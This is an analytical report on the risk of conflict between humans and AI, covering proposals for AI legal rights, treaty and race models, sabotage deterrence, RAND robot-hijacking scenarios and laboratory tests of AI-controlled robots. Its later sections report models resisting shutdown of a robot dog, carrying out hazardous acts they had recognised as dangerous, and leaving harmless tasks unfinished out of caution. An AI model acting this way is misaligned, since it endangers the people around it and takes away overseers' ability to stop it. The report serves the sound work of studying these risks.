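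More frequent or larger trades would solve this. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, peace is better for each side than attacking if trade brings each more than 500 a year, which would take about 167 trades of the size in the example. The gains from a single year of trade would have to exceed a tenth of everything a successful attacker could expect to get. They might, but nothing in the model suggests that they would.

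A second difficulty is that an attacker in the model ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. In the three-round version in the article's appendix, each trade is worth 4 and an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 10. Two sides that trade three times finish with 12, so neither attacks. But if a side could attack in the third round and keep the 8 it had already earned, it would finish with 18. Both sides could foresee this, so each would have reason to attack in the second round, and then in the first. Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation depends on there being no fixed last round. The prospect of future trade restrains an attacker, but the value of that trade has to keep pace with the growing wealth that a victor could seize.

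The authors concede that peace is not guaranteed even if trade is worth more than an attack. A side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing, so each should still attack if it expects the other to. The more trade is worth, the more likely an attack must seem before striking first is justified. Their payoffs imply that when trade is worth 5,001, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other side will attack is enough. The chance needed rises to one in two when trade is worth 6,000, and to five in six when it is worth 10,000.

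For this reason they would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People could make a weak system work for nothing, so choosing to pay it would be a costly and therefore believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. A review of trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence gives the idea some plausibility, but we can learn little from it about AI systems, because people have similar needs and can't copy themselves.

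### What people could sell

The scheme fails if people have nothing that AI systems want to buy. Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work, so she would hire a slower accountant for $300. In the same way, an AI system that was short of chips and wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself.

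Whether an AI system gains from keeping the peace depends on which resource it is short of. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. The authors accept that an AI system short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade, but peace also requires the AI side to gain more from trade than it could by taking everything people own. The lawyer in the example cannot seize the accountant's house, so the example doesn't address whether trade would be more profitable than seizure.

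Robots make this harder. Salib and Goldstein count handling objects among the things people still do better than machines, but they don't expect that advantage to last very long. A robot that could replace a faulty part in a data centre would take over the job they use as an example. Progress in frontier robotics would therefore reduce what AI systems had to lose by fighting, while also giving them the physical means to fight.

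### Wealth, confiscation and other objections

Rights might also speed up the transfer of power to machines. An AI system could spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence until people could no longer threaten it. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could delay a war people might have won until they were certain to lose it. If the first AGIs are already that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They reply that in their model war is practically assured without rights, so rights can't make it more likely. But this result depends on their starting assumption that humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma. If peace had a fair chance without rights, making AI systems richer could make peace less likely.

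Their better reply is to attach duties to the rights. AI systems would have no right to improve or copy themselves without human oversight, and no general right to privacy. The law could forbid them from buying weapons or political influence and require them to record how they use their computing power. Fines would have some effect, because the systems would own property they could lose. The penalty would depend on how far an offence helped the system escape control, even if it had not yet hurt anybody. People could also keep some means of retaliation, such as an off-switch that works only some of the time or a way to cripple the production of advanced chips.

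Those duties would still leave AI systems some legal ways to gain power. For example, they might buy up so much farmland for data centres that many people could no longer afford food. Legislators would then want to intervene, and an AI system that foresaw this would have to consider how secure its property was.

Legislatures could tax away whatever AI systems earned, and the systems would have no vote. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because everyone would lose the benefits of dealing with them. But one of their footnotes gives a counterexample, in which the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants of Jewish descent and damaged the country's trade, and the king and nobility could do little about it. Those who take the wealth don't always suffer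 from the loss of trade. Voters whose wages had fallen because of AI might also feel they had little to lose. The model also leaves out partial confiscation. A government could take half of what AI systems owned and leave them just enough reason to go on trading, but each time it did so, peace would be worth less to them.

The argument applies only to AI systems that respond to incentives, have goals that money can advance, plan well ahead and expect to last long enough to benefit. A system whose goal ends next week would gain nothing from a long series of trades. Salib and Goldstein see an advantage in basing the argument on behaviour, which people can observe, because nobody knows how to test for consciousness. Present systems also make bad bargains. For example, a customer talked one company's chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an order worth £8,000. Salib and Goldstein compare such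 systems to children, who can cancel their contracts in most American states, and would delay the rights until AI systems could use them to their own benefit. They leave open how to count AI systems, so it isn't clear who would own the money or pay a fine if a million copies were running at once.

Few people are likely to welcome legal rights for AI systems. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* favours giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for, but says that legal rights for misaligned systems would look risky and probably be very unpopular. AI companies would also object, because they would lose part of the income that makes such systems worth building.

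### If another country does not recognise the rights

Salib and Goldstein say they mainly model decisions within a country, where ordinary law can be enforced, and leave global governance to later work. They do not settle whether rights granted to an AI system in one country would protect anyone if another country seized, copied or deleted the system. The rest of this section is inference from their model.

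If country A grants AI systems these rights and country B does not, B could steal a copy of a system and make it work without pay. The original would keep its contracts in A, but it would have to compete with an unpaid copy of itself, so it would earn less and have less reason to keep the peace. If B deleted the system's copies in B, the system could sue in A, but courts generally refuse to judge another state's official acts.

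People in A might suffer for what B does. The payoff table treats humanity as one player, but an AI system would have to consider every government able to attack it. If trade were worth 5,500 to the system, it should keep the peace as long as it put the chance of a human attack below one in three. With ten such governments, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is about 40 per cent. The system might fight only B, or side with A against B. That would be better for people in A, but it could still draw them into a war between states.

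An international agreement would have to require states to recognise AI systems that hold rights in other countries, much as they recognise foreign companies, and forbid states to seize or copy such systems. It would need a rule about which copy of a system holds the rights and a way to bring claims against governments. The systems' duties would also have to apply across borders. Otherwise an AI system could earn money in one country and spend it in another on improving itself without oversight.

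If country A granted AI systems rights and country B did not, those rights would still offer some protection. A would have its own reasons to defend a system it traded with, and a system with copies in A would survive deletion in B. But A cannot make promises for B, and an AI system that feared B might act before finding out whether A would help.

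## Theory: why one country's rules may not be enough

A government can license its own laboratories, limit how fast their systems improve and even grant those systems rights, but its laws generally don't apply to laboratories in other countries. Whether that matters depends on how much harm can come from abroad, and on whether foreign competition makes governments careless about regulating their own laboratories.

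### Harm from abroad

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI needs international rules partly because its harms cross borders and partly because the companies that develop it work in several countries. The AI agents that hacked into another company in 2026 could probably have reached one in another country. In an older example from biology, the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably came from a research laboratory, according to genetic evidence cited in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

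This reasoning fits loss of control and hijacking better than accidents. If a robot crushes a worker, the harm happens in one country, and that country's inspectors can close the factory.

The common claim that everyone is only as safe as the least careful developer makes them is true in some cases but not in others. Suppose five developers each have a 4 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 18 per cent. A country that was home to four of them could cut the risk to 4 per cent by itself by making those four perfectly safe. Now suppose those four have a 1 per cent chance each and the fifth, abroad, has a 15 per cent chance. The total risk is again about 18 per cent, but the same national effort would only cut it to 15 per cent.

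Competition could also make the four careful developers less careful. Tallberg and colleagues warn that states with looser rules might gain an advantage, and that this could lead other states to loosen theirs.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a simple game in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions do not affect this probability.

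A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others pick. Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, or about 0.0067. A win is worth 1, so the team gains 0.0067. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster to the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams lower their safety until *s* = 0.75. A win is then worth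 only 0.75, so the gain and the loss from a further cut of 0.01 are both 0.005. At that safety level, the chance of disaster is 25 per cent.

In general, teams that know nothing choose *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if µ is at least *en*. A third team makes things worse. Each team now wins only a third of the time, so its own carelessness harms it less, but it gains just as much as before by reducing safety. Safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster doubles.

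The teams' choices depend on what they know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). In the two-team example, this is half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

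Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9 and both teams know it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.7. Its rival could then win with a slightly higher score by choosing a safety level just under 0.2. The rival would prefer that nearly 0.2 chance of success to losing, which would get it nothing. The leader is secure only at a safety level of 0.3, because the rival could then overtake it only by making disaster certain.

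| What the teams know | Winner's safety when capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9 | Chance of disaster in that race | Average chance, two teams | Average chance, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 0.60 | 40% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.30 | 70% | 52% | 63% |

These results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 6, adding a third team lowers the risk slightly, from 3.7 to 3.1 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the strongest of three is seldom weak. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1.5, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's choose complete safety. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 30 per cent if both capabilities are public, so openness is slightly safer between moderately hostile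 rivals.

The finding about information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part, and find that public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge unless small leads are nearly decisive. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. During the Second World War, the American government kept developing the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail. So the race model is a poor argument for secrecy in general, though it suggests that publishing test results could be dangerous when two hostile rivals are almost level.

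The teams in the model need not belong to different countries. If they were all in one country, its government could solve the problem by setting a minimum level of safety for all of them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much difference such a common rule could make. Without one, three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At the common pace that would suit them best, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the size of the gap is only illustrative. But a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule does, because its rivals slow only part of the way. This would be an argument for a treaty, and not just a statute, if some of those rivals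 answered to another government.

### Treaties without an enforcer

No higher authority enforces agreements between states, and a state may refuse to sign a treaty or withdraw after giving notice. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett therefore concludes that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must do better inside it than outside. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes a treaty as stable when no member has a reason to leave and no outsider has a reason to join.

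The numbers in this example are invented, but the logic is Barrett's. Ten countries can each choose to restrain their AI developers. A country that does so loses 5, but its restraint gives every country, including itself, a gain of 2. A country that acts alone therefore loses 3 overall, while if all ten act, each gains 20 − 5 = 15. But a country that then drops out gains 18 from the other nine's restraint, with no loss of its own. The nine could threaten to give up restraint in response, but nobody would believe them because each would lose 13 by doing so.

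A treaty among three of the countries does hold. Each member gains 6 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the remaining two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they stop. The country that left then gets nothing. No fourth country joins, since it gets 6 by staying out and only 3 by joining.

If each country's restraint were worth only 0.6 to the others, the stable treaty would have nine members, each gaining only 0.4. Barrett calls it depressing that cooperation is often hardest where there is most to gain. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) finds that even three countries are too many for full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can cooperate fully on others.

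An agreement is easier to sustain between two countries. Suppose that a country loses 5 units by restraining itself, but its restraint gains each country, itself included, 3 units. If both restrain themselves, each has a net gain of 1. If one quits, the other does better by quitting too, so each can believably threaten to quit if the other does. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore be self-enforcing, as long as no third country could build comparable systems.

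Larger treaties need a way to penalize countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer threatened to restrict trade with countries that did not join. In the ten-country example, a sanction that reduced a leaver's payoff by more than 3 would be enough. Each country would then want to join if enough others did. In a presentation on climate pledges, Barrett describes the international system as very good at such coordination and very bad at enforcement. But trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them. The ozone sanctions were believable mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to outsiders. An AI treaty could threaten to withhold advanced chips for the same reason, though the countries that make them would lose sales.

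Barrett argues that a punishment strong enough to keep states from leaving will also deter smaller breaches. That holds only if the other members notice the breach.

### The case against international control

Many opponents of limits think that limits would hand the lead to whoever cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates when this would happen between two countries, again with illustrative numbers. The follower starts six months behind, and at first 81 per cent of its progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

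If the leader and the follower both agree to pause, each has to watch for a secret restart by the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a follower that cheated would reach the frozen frontier. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months. This leaves the leader less time to respond, so deterring the follower takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

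The openness that reassures a rival can also endanger a country's own security. The calculation leaves out this risk, which Gan takes from earlier work on why arms control is rare. Still, fear of cheating is an even stronger argument against national limits, which bind only one side. In the same model, some national rules make the leader's own laboratories safer but raise the risk for the world, because the follower catches up just when the systems are most dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself to restraint on its own, and suggests that an agreement between several countries might offer stronger ways to do so.

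Other critics deny that AI development is a true arms race. Armstrong and colleagues assume a finish line and a single winner, but if several developers can sell good systems at the same time, coming second is not ruinous. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously and would both lose them in a disaster. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, without any government telling them to. At risk levels in between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. But the firms in the model know the size of the risk and care only about their own profits. Real firms that underestimated the danger, or ignored what everyone else stood to lose, could go on racing when they should stop.

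National law might also provide most of the protection needed. A handful of companies in the United States, China and Europe develop most frontier AI and robots, so a few governments could regulate nearly all of this development without waiting for a treaty. Liability law gives companies a reason to prevent damage by making them pay for it, and a company usually knows its machines better than any inspector does. Liability may be most of what people need to deal with robot accidents and careless security. It works badly for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company can't compensate anyone and victims abroad may have no court that can make the company pay.

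A global authority would also concentrate power. To enforce limits everywhere, it would need access to data centres and control over chips, and it might end up holding the strongest AI systems. If one government or faction captured it, no rival could resist and nobody could move out of its reach. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related but more ordinary fear, that government intervention would mainly protect established firms from competition. These are good reasons to distrust a world monopoly on advanced AI, but they are much weaker objections to Barrett's kind of treaty. States enforce such a treaty on each other and can leave it, and it is more likely to fail from too little power than from too much.

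### Deterrence through sabotage

Rival states might restrain each other by threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could keep control of it and overpower its rivals, or lose control and endanger everyone (AI Safety Newsletter, *Superintelligence Strategy*). Its rivals lose either way, so they have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, for instance by cyberattack. If every state expects such sabotage, none gains by trying to build superintelligence.

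A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than most treaty sanctions, because the saboteur removes a danger to itself. But it is also a threat of preventive attack, the kind of war that Fearon's theory predicts when one side is about to become much stronger.

The machine-written Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists objections from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: a rival's progress is hard to observe, red lines are unclear, conflict could escalate, and the comparison with nuclear deterrence fits poorly. It only outlines these objections, so the explanation here is this report's own. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterwards, but sabotage has to happen before the superintelligence exists. Rivals must therefore judge from outside how close a project is, and a better algorithm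 may not change what a data centre looks like. A state may act too late if it waits for proof, or attack a harmless project if it acts on suspicion. The threatened sabotage includes missile strikes on data centres, and a country that suffered one might well strike back.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. On this view, the danger of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts deterrence as a doctrine, and the task is to make the standoff more stable. Rivals would have to agree on which projects were intolerable and be able to monitor them, as they would under a treaty. Deterrence would also not protect against a system that escaped its developers' control before any rival thought it worth sabotaging.

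## Scenario studies and laboratory tests of AI-controlled robots

The bargaining model gives an AI system some chance of winning a war but does not specify its means of fighting, which could include robots. Policy researchers have written scenarios about what an attacker could do with a country's robots, and engineers have tested whether AI models controlling real and simulated machines refuse dangerous tasks and stop when they should.

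### A country's robots in hostile hands

Vermeer and colleagues open their RAND paper by comparing forecasts of the number of robots worldwide with the US government's civilian and military staff. They warn that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who are supposed to protect people from them. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance because it sets a worldwide count against one country's officials. The number of robots also matters little while they operate independently, but it would matter if one attacker could direct many of them at once, which is the danger behind the paper's warning about a hostile software update.

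An attacker might exploit a flaw that many robots share, or might control the company that sends their updates. The paper calls this an "insider threat" because the robot is already in the house or the refinery, like a disloyal employee. AGI would make the threat worse because it might be able to plan for each of ten thousand robots, which no gang could steer by hand. The warning therefore assumes that robots can do serious harm and that an AI can coordinate them.

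The paper sorts the possible attacks by who carries them out and how bad they are.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Insurgency using AI and robots | General war using AI and robots |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening rival groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
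| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

The paper's table has no row for an AI that acts on its own behalf. The text mentions misaligned AGI only as an alternative to a hostile state in the worst cases, so most of the paper is about hijacking. The paper also leaves out robots that an enemy state might build and send to war.

Its most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About a million people live or work nearby. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack damages a significant part of the country's refining capacity and disrupts a third of its container shipping. Repairs are slow because nobody trusts the robots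 any more, and the robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to do the work.

The paper gives no probability for this scenario, and a vivid story can seem likelier than it is. If a plan has six steps and each has an even chance of working, the whole plan succeeds about once in 64 attempts. But attackers can choose among many plans, so the chance that one eventually works may be much higher than the chance that any particular plan does. The scenario does suggest useful interventions, such as keeping driverless vehicles away from fuel tanks.

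The robots that worry Vermeer and colleagues most combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. A robot that can move around and handle tools can go where people go and use what they use, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, which can't pick up a tool, or a factory arm, which is fixed in place. If it also carried its own AI model, it could probably keep working after someone cut its network connection.

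### What the remedies would cost

The paper arranges its remedies in a pyramid. At the base, makers design robots to be safe, for example by having a failing machine pull over and wait. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. At the top are liability, standards, statutes and bans, such as a ban on arming civilian robots. Safe design depends mostly on makers who mean well, so the upper layers have to deal with those who don't.

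The proposals repeatedly draw on least functionality, a principle from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the hardware and software its job requires, and regulators should ask for a reason before anyone adds more. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner, for example, can do little harm because it has no arms. But this principle conflicts with the purpose of humanoids, which people buy because they can do jobs that nobody listed in advance. Applying it strictly would give buyers a set of specialised machines instead.

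Vermeer and colleagues also give examples of rules that a government might adopt, though these would need careful weighing in practice. One would ban AGI from the software that controls a robot. Narrower AI would control the robot instead, and an AGI could help create that software only with a human's permission and supervision. This might stop a misaligned system from moving into a robot body, but it would also outlaw the most capable general-purpose robots. Because definitions of AGI vary, a maker could also claim that its model didn't quite qualify.

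Another rule would allow software updates only by cable, at authorised charging stations, while the robot is at rest. This would stop outsiders from sending updates over the air. It would not protect against a hostile manufacturer, because the authorised stations would deliver the manufacturer's updates. A robot with a known flaw would also stay vulnerable until it next plugged in.

Under the rules on wireless signals, robots should ignore all unauthorised sources but have receivers for human controllers, for signals that warn them away from sensitive places, and for commands to shut down safely. Each receiver gives people a way to regain control of a robot, but it could also let an attacker take control. Encryption lowers that risk, though someone who stole the keys to the shutdown channel might be able to halt every robot in a city.

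The paper finds few if any "no regrets" restrictions, meaning ones that would make people safer without hurting the economy, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. It argues that some makers would follow the wording of a ban while evading its purpose, and that inspectors probably could not keep up with so many machines. It therefore favors rules that depend on the setting, which would allow a robot vacuum cleaner in most homes and offices but not in the Oval Office.

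Although the paper describes a possible danger to humanity, the institutions it offers as models are American, such as the agencies that regulate flying and investigate crashes. It suggests that the United States consider securing its supply chains, building more robots at home, preventing exports of sensitive technology and watching Chinese investment in American robot companies. This makes sense for hijackings in American cities, since the United States can refuse to admit any robot that breaks its rules, wherever it comes from. But those rules would not protect people in other countries, or stop a misaligned AI from using robots where the law was looser. China has the same reason to distrust American robots, and if each country relied only on its own suppliers, neither would gain any assurance about what the other was building.

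### Other harms and slow institutions

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups. Physical risks include deliberate and accidental injury. Informational risks include home robots that record their owners or tell them falsehoods. Economic risks are lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power. Social risks range from biased treatment to unhealthy attachment and uncertainty about who is to blame for an accident. Perlo and colleagues compared these risks with existing American, British and EU policies and found that the policies cover physical and informational risks best and seriously lack rules for all the economic ones.

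Of the risks in the taxonomy, only the physical ones are themselves human-machine conflict, but the concentration of power could lead to it. An employer or ruler who no longer needs human workers has less reason to listen to them, and the review mentions a coup involving robots as a possible extreme. The robots in such a coup might be obeying their owners, so making robots obedient would not prevent it. A regulator can use the taxonomy to see which harms a safety rule leaves out, but it doesn't estimate which harms are most likely.

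Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that the main danger is robots spreading faster than public institutions can notice and respond. Governments take time to see what the machines are doing, then to act, and then to get help to the people who have lost out. In a warehouse, for instance, robots may take over the carrying while people go on picking and packing. Nobody loses a job at first, so the change doesn't appear in employment figures.

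This argument is mostly about work and income, but a safety agency could face the same delay if it learned only after an accident that a fleet of robots had changed its AI model. Liu would require large users to report which system and model version they run, where it works and which tasks it has taken over. Crossing a set threshold would trigger a review, for example if robots' working hours rose by more than 20 per cent within a year and workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. The thresholds are only illustrations, and he concedes that there is little data on robots that run general-purpose models.

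Reporting of this kind is also a way to avoid a problem with RAND's call to act early. A technology is easiest to shape before it spreads, but that is also when people know least about its effects, so a ban written now might restrict the wrong feature. A country could introduce a duty to report without a treaty, since the duty would apply mainly where a robot operates.

### Whether robots refuse dangerous tasks

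In 2025, Perlo and colleagues complained that there were few reliable tests of embodied AI. Some early tests placed AI models in simulated homes. SafeAgentBench had 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and models refused only 5 to 10 per cent of the hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). *AGENTSAFE* (2025) used 1,350 hazardous tasks in 45 scenarios and also found that models often failed to reject dangerous commands. Low refusal could mean that a model didn't understand the danger. To rule that out, researchers have to ask the same model about the same task in words.

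*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on five tasks, first in text and then in control of a simulated two-armed robot. The tasks were stabbing a baby doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, putting a screwdriver into a toaster, putting a power bank into water, and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup.

| What the model does | Share of dangerous requests refused |
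|---|---|
| Answers a user who asks for instructions | 73% |
| Describes its plan as a robot at the table | 84% |
| Writes a program for the robot | 25% |
| Sees camera images and directs the grippers | 19% |
| Does the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Sees camera images and directs the joints | 19% |

The list of objects made no difference, so missing information can't explain the fall. Six of the models then controlled a real robot in 864 trials. They refused 18 per cent of the time when they directed the grippers. The three that also directed the joints refused in 41 per cent of those trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, refused none on the real robot.

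The trial records suggest several causes. Some models didn't recognise an object, and two mistook the doll for a kind of bag. Others recognised the object but didn't consider what would happen. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those it still tried to pour. In 174 trials, a model agreed to put the can on the burner and never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion. Stabbing a doll hurts nobody, so that task is a better test of consistency than of danger. Each task also had only one wording.

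A much smaller experiment suggests one reason for the gap. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a low-cost physical robot arm and gave it three harmful instructions, such as putting a knife in a toy basket, five times each. The model refused none of the 15 and completed four. The other 11 failed because the arm was clumsy. When the model was shown the same opening images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction, it declined all 15 and accepted all 15 harmless alternatives. The software running the arm prompted the model only for the next movement, and the only option for declining was meant for goals that could not be achieved. Three of the model's 464 responses during the trials mentioned the harm.

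Grover tried asking the model first, but only on recorded images. This safeguard looks easy to apply. However, the question itself prompts the model to consider safety, and asking it only once, at the start, would miss a danger that arose later.

Often an instruction is harmless in itself but dangerous to carry out in the robot's surroundings. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven such tasks, set in a laboratory and a family kitchen. In one, the model has to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Every task was run in six setups, ranging from a question in a chat to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. The information needed to recognise the danger was available in every setup. Over 11,480 trials, including harmless versions of the tasks, the share of hazardous tasks that ended in the unsafe act rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per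 cent with the simulated arm.

The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2 to 80 per cent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80 and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. The three closed models, which stay under their developers' control, showed no measurable increase. In 73 per cent of the unsafe trials across all settings, the model had pointed out the danger before going ahead. DeepSeek's model noted that mixing two liquids would release chlorine gas, then poured one into the other and planned to mention the gas in its report. Models that had first declined also gave in to an insistent user about twice as often when controlling the arm as in chat.

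Caution can also make a robot less useful. The two GPT models took the unsafe action in at most 10 per cent of trials in any setting, but with step-by-step control they left 20 and 28 per cent of the harmless tasks unfinished. A regulator who counted only refusals would overlook these failures and give the best score to a robot that did nothing.

GPT-6 Astra looks reckless in one of these studies and careful in another. The studies used different tasks and different software around the model. In *SayDo*, the robot could speak to its operator and stop at any point, while Grover's setup offered no obvious way to object. Neither study isolates the effect of the software, so it is only a plausible explanation for the difference in behavior. If it is right, a buyer could learn little about a robot's safety from a certificate for its AI model, and inspectors would have to test the model and robot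 together, as sold. A country can require such tests for its own market, even when anybody can download the model.

The tests so far used general models that can answer in words. Many robots run on vision-language-action models, which produce only movements and so cannot refuse an instruction, as *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) points out. Any refusal has to come from a separate check, and the study found that checks on the wording of instructions caught mostly openly harmful requests and missed harm that was only implied. Results with ordinary users are also little evidence of how a robot would behave under hijackers, who may jailbreak it first.

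### Starting and stopping

Refusing a task does little good if the robot moves anyway. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models without any instruction, from 200 starting positions in a simulated kitchen. All six started moving every time, and five completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5 to 94 per cent of the trials. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. This is probably because their training pairs every input with a movement and never shows a robot waiting. Retraining one model to hold still prevented unwanted tasks when it had no real instruction, but the arm still drifted, and the model still moved when asked to do something impossible.

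Stopping a robot partway through a task is harder still. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, retrained a robot model in several ways so that it would no longer perform a forbidden task. Some versions never turned on a stove when they started the task themselves, but did so every time when they took over midway from the original model. Other versions left a task unfinished by dropping the bottle they were holding. The researchers then trained the model to hold its position and keep its grip, which cut completion of forbidden tasks after a takeover from 99.7 to 1.3 per cent, with no recorded drops. They used this method only for tasks in which staying still was safe, so it would not suit a robot that has pinned someone to a wall and needs to let go.

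In the experiments above, the robot failed to stop because of how it had learned to move. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports a more worrying failure, in which a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown. The dog was patrolling a room with a clearly labelled shutdown button, and the model resisted in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicitly telling the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

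Researchers disagree about what this resistance to shutdown means. BlueDot reports that a Google DeepMind team attributed earlier results from Palisade's software tests to unclear instructions rather than self-preservation. That probably explains some cases, since clearer instructions reduce the resistance. It fits less well with the software tests in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), in which some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Still, a model could avoid shutdown to finish a patrol without caring about its own survival. The motive makes no difference to someone in the robot's way, but it matters for judging whether these trials foreshadow a war between humans and machines, which would require AI systems with lasting aims of their own.

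A switch that cuts the power without involving the AI model would be harder for the model to resist. That may be enough for a wheeled robot, but a humanoid stopped in mid-stride can fall on the person who pressed the switch. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes software that estimates whether the robot can halt without falling and, if it can't, softens the fall. Under RAND's rule on safe shutdown, every type of robot body would need similar software, and inspectors would have to trust learned software to make the stop safe.

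### From the laboratory to everyday use

Simulators can give misleading results. *SafeMind* (2025) reports that objects may float in mid-air in two simulators that researchers often use for safety tests. The simulation by Sun and colleagues gave results close to those from the real robot. When the same six models directed the grippers, the refusal rate was 19 per cent in simulation and 18 per cent on the real robot. This is good evidence that the simulation is reliable for five tasks on one type of robot at a laboratory table, but not that it would be reliable for a crowded street.

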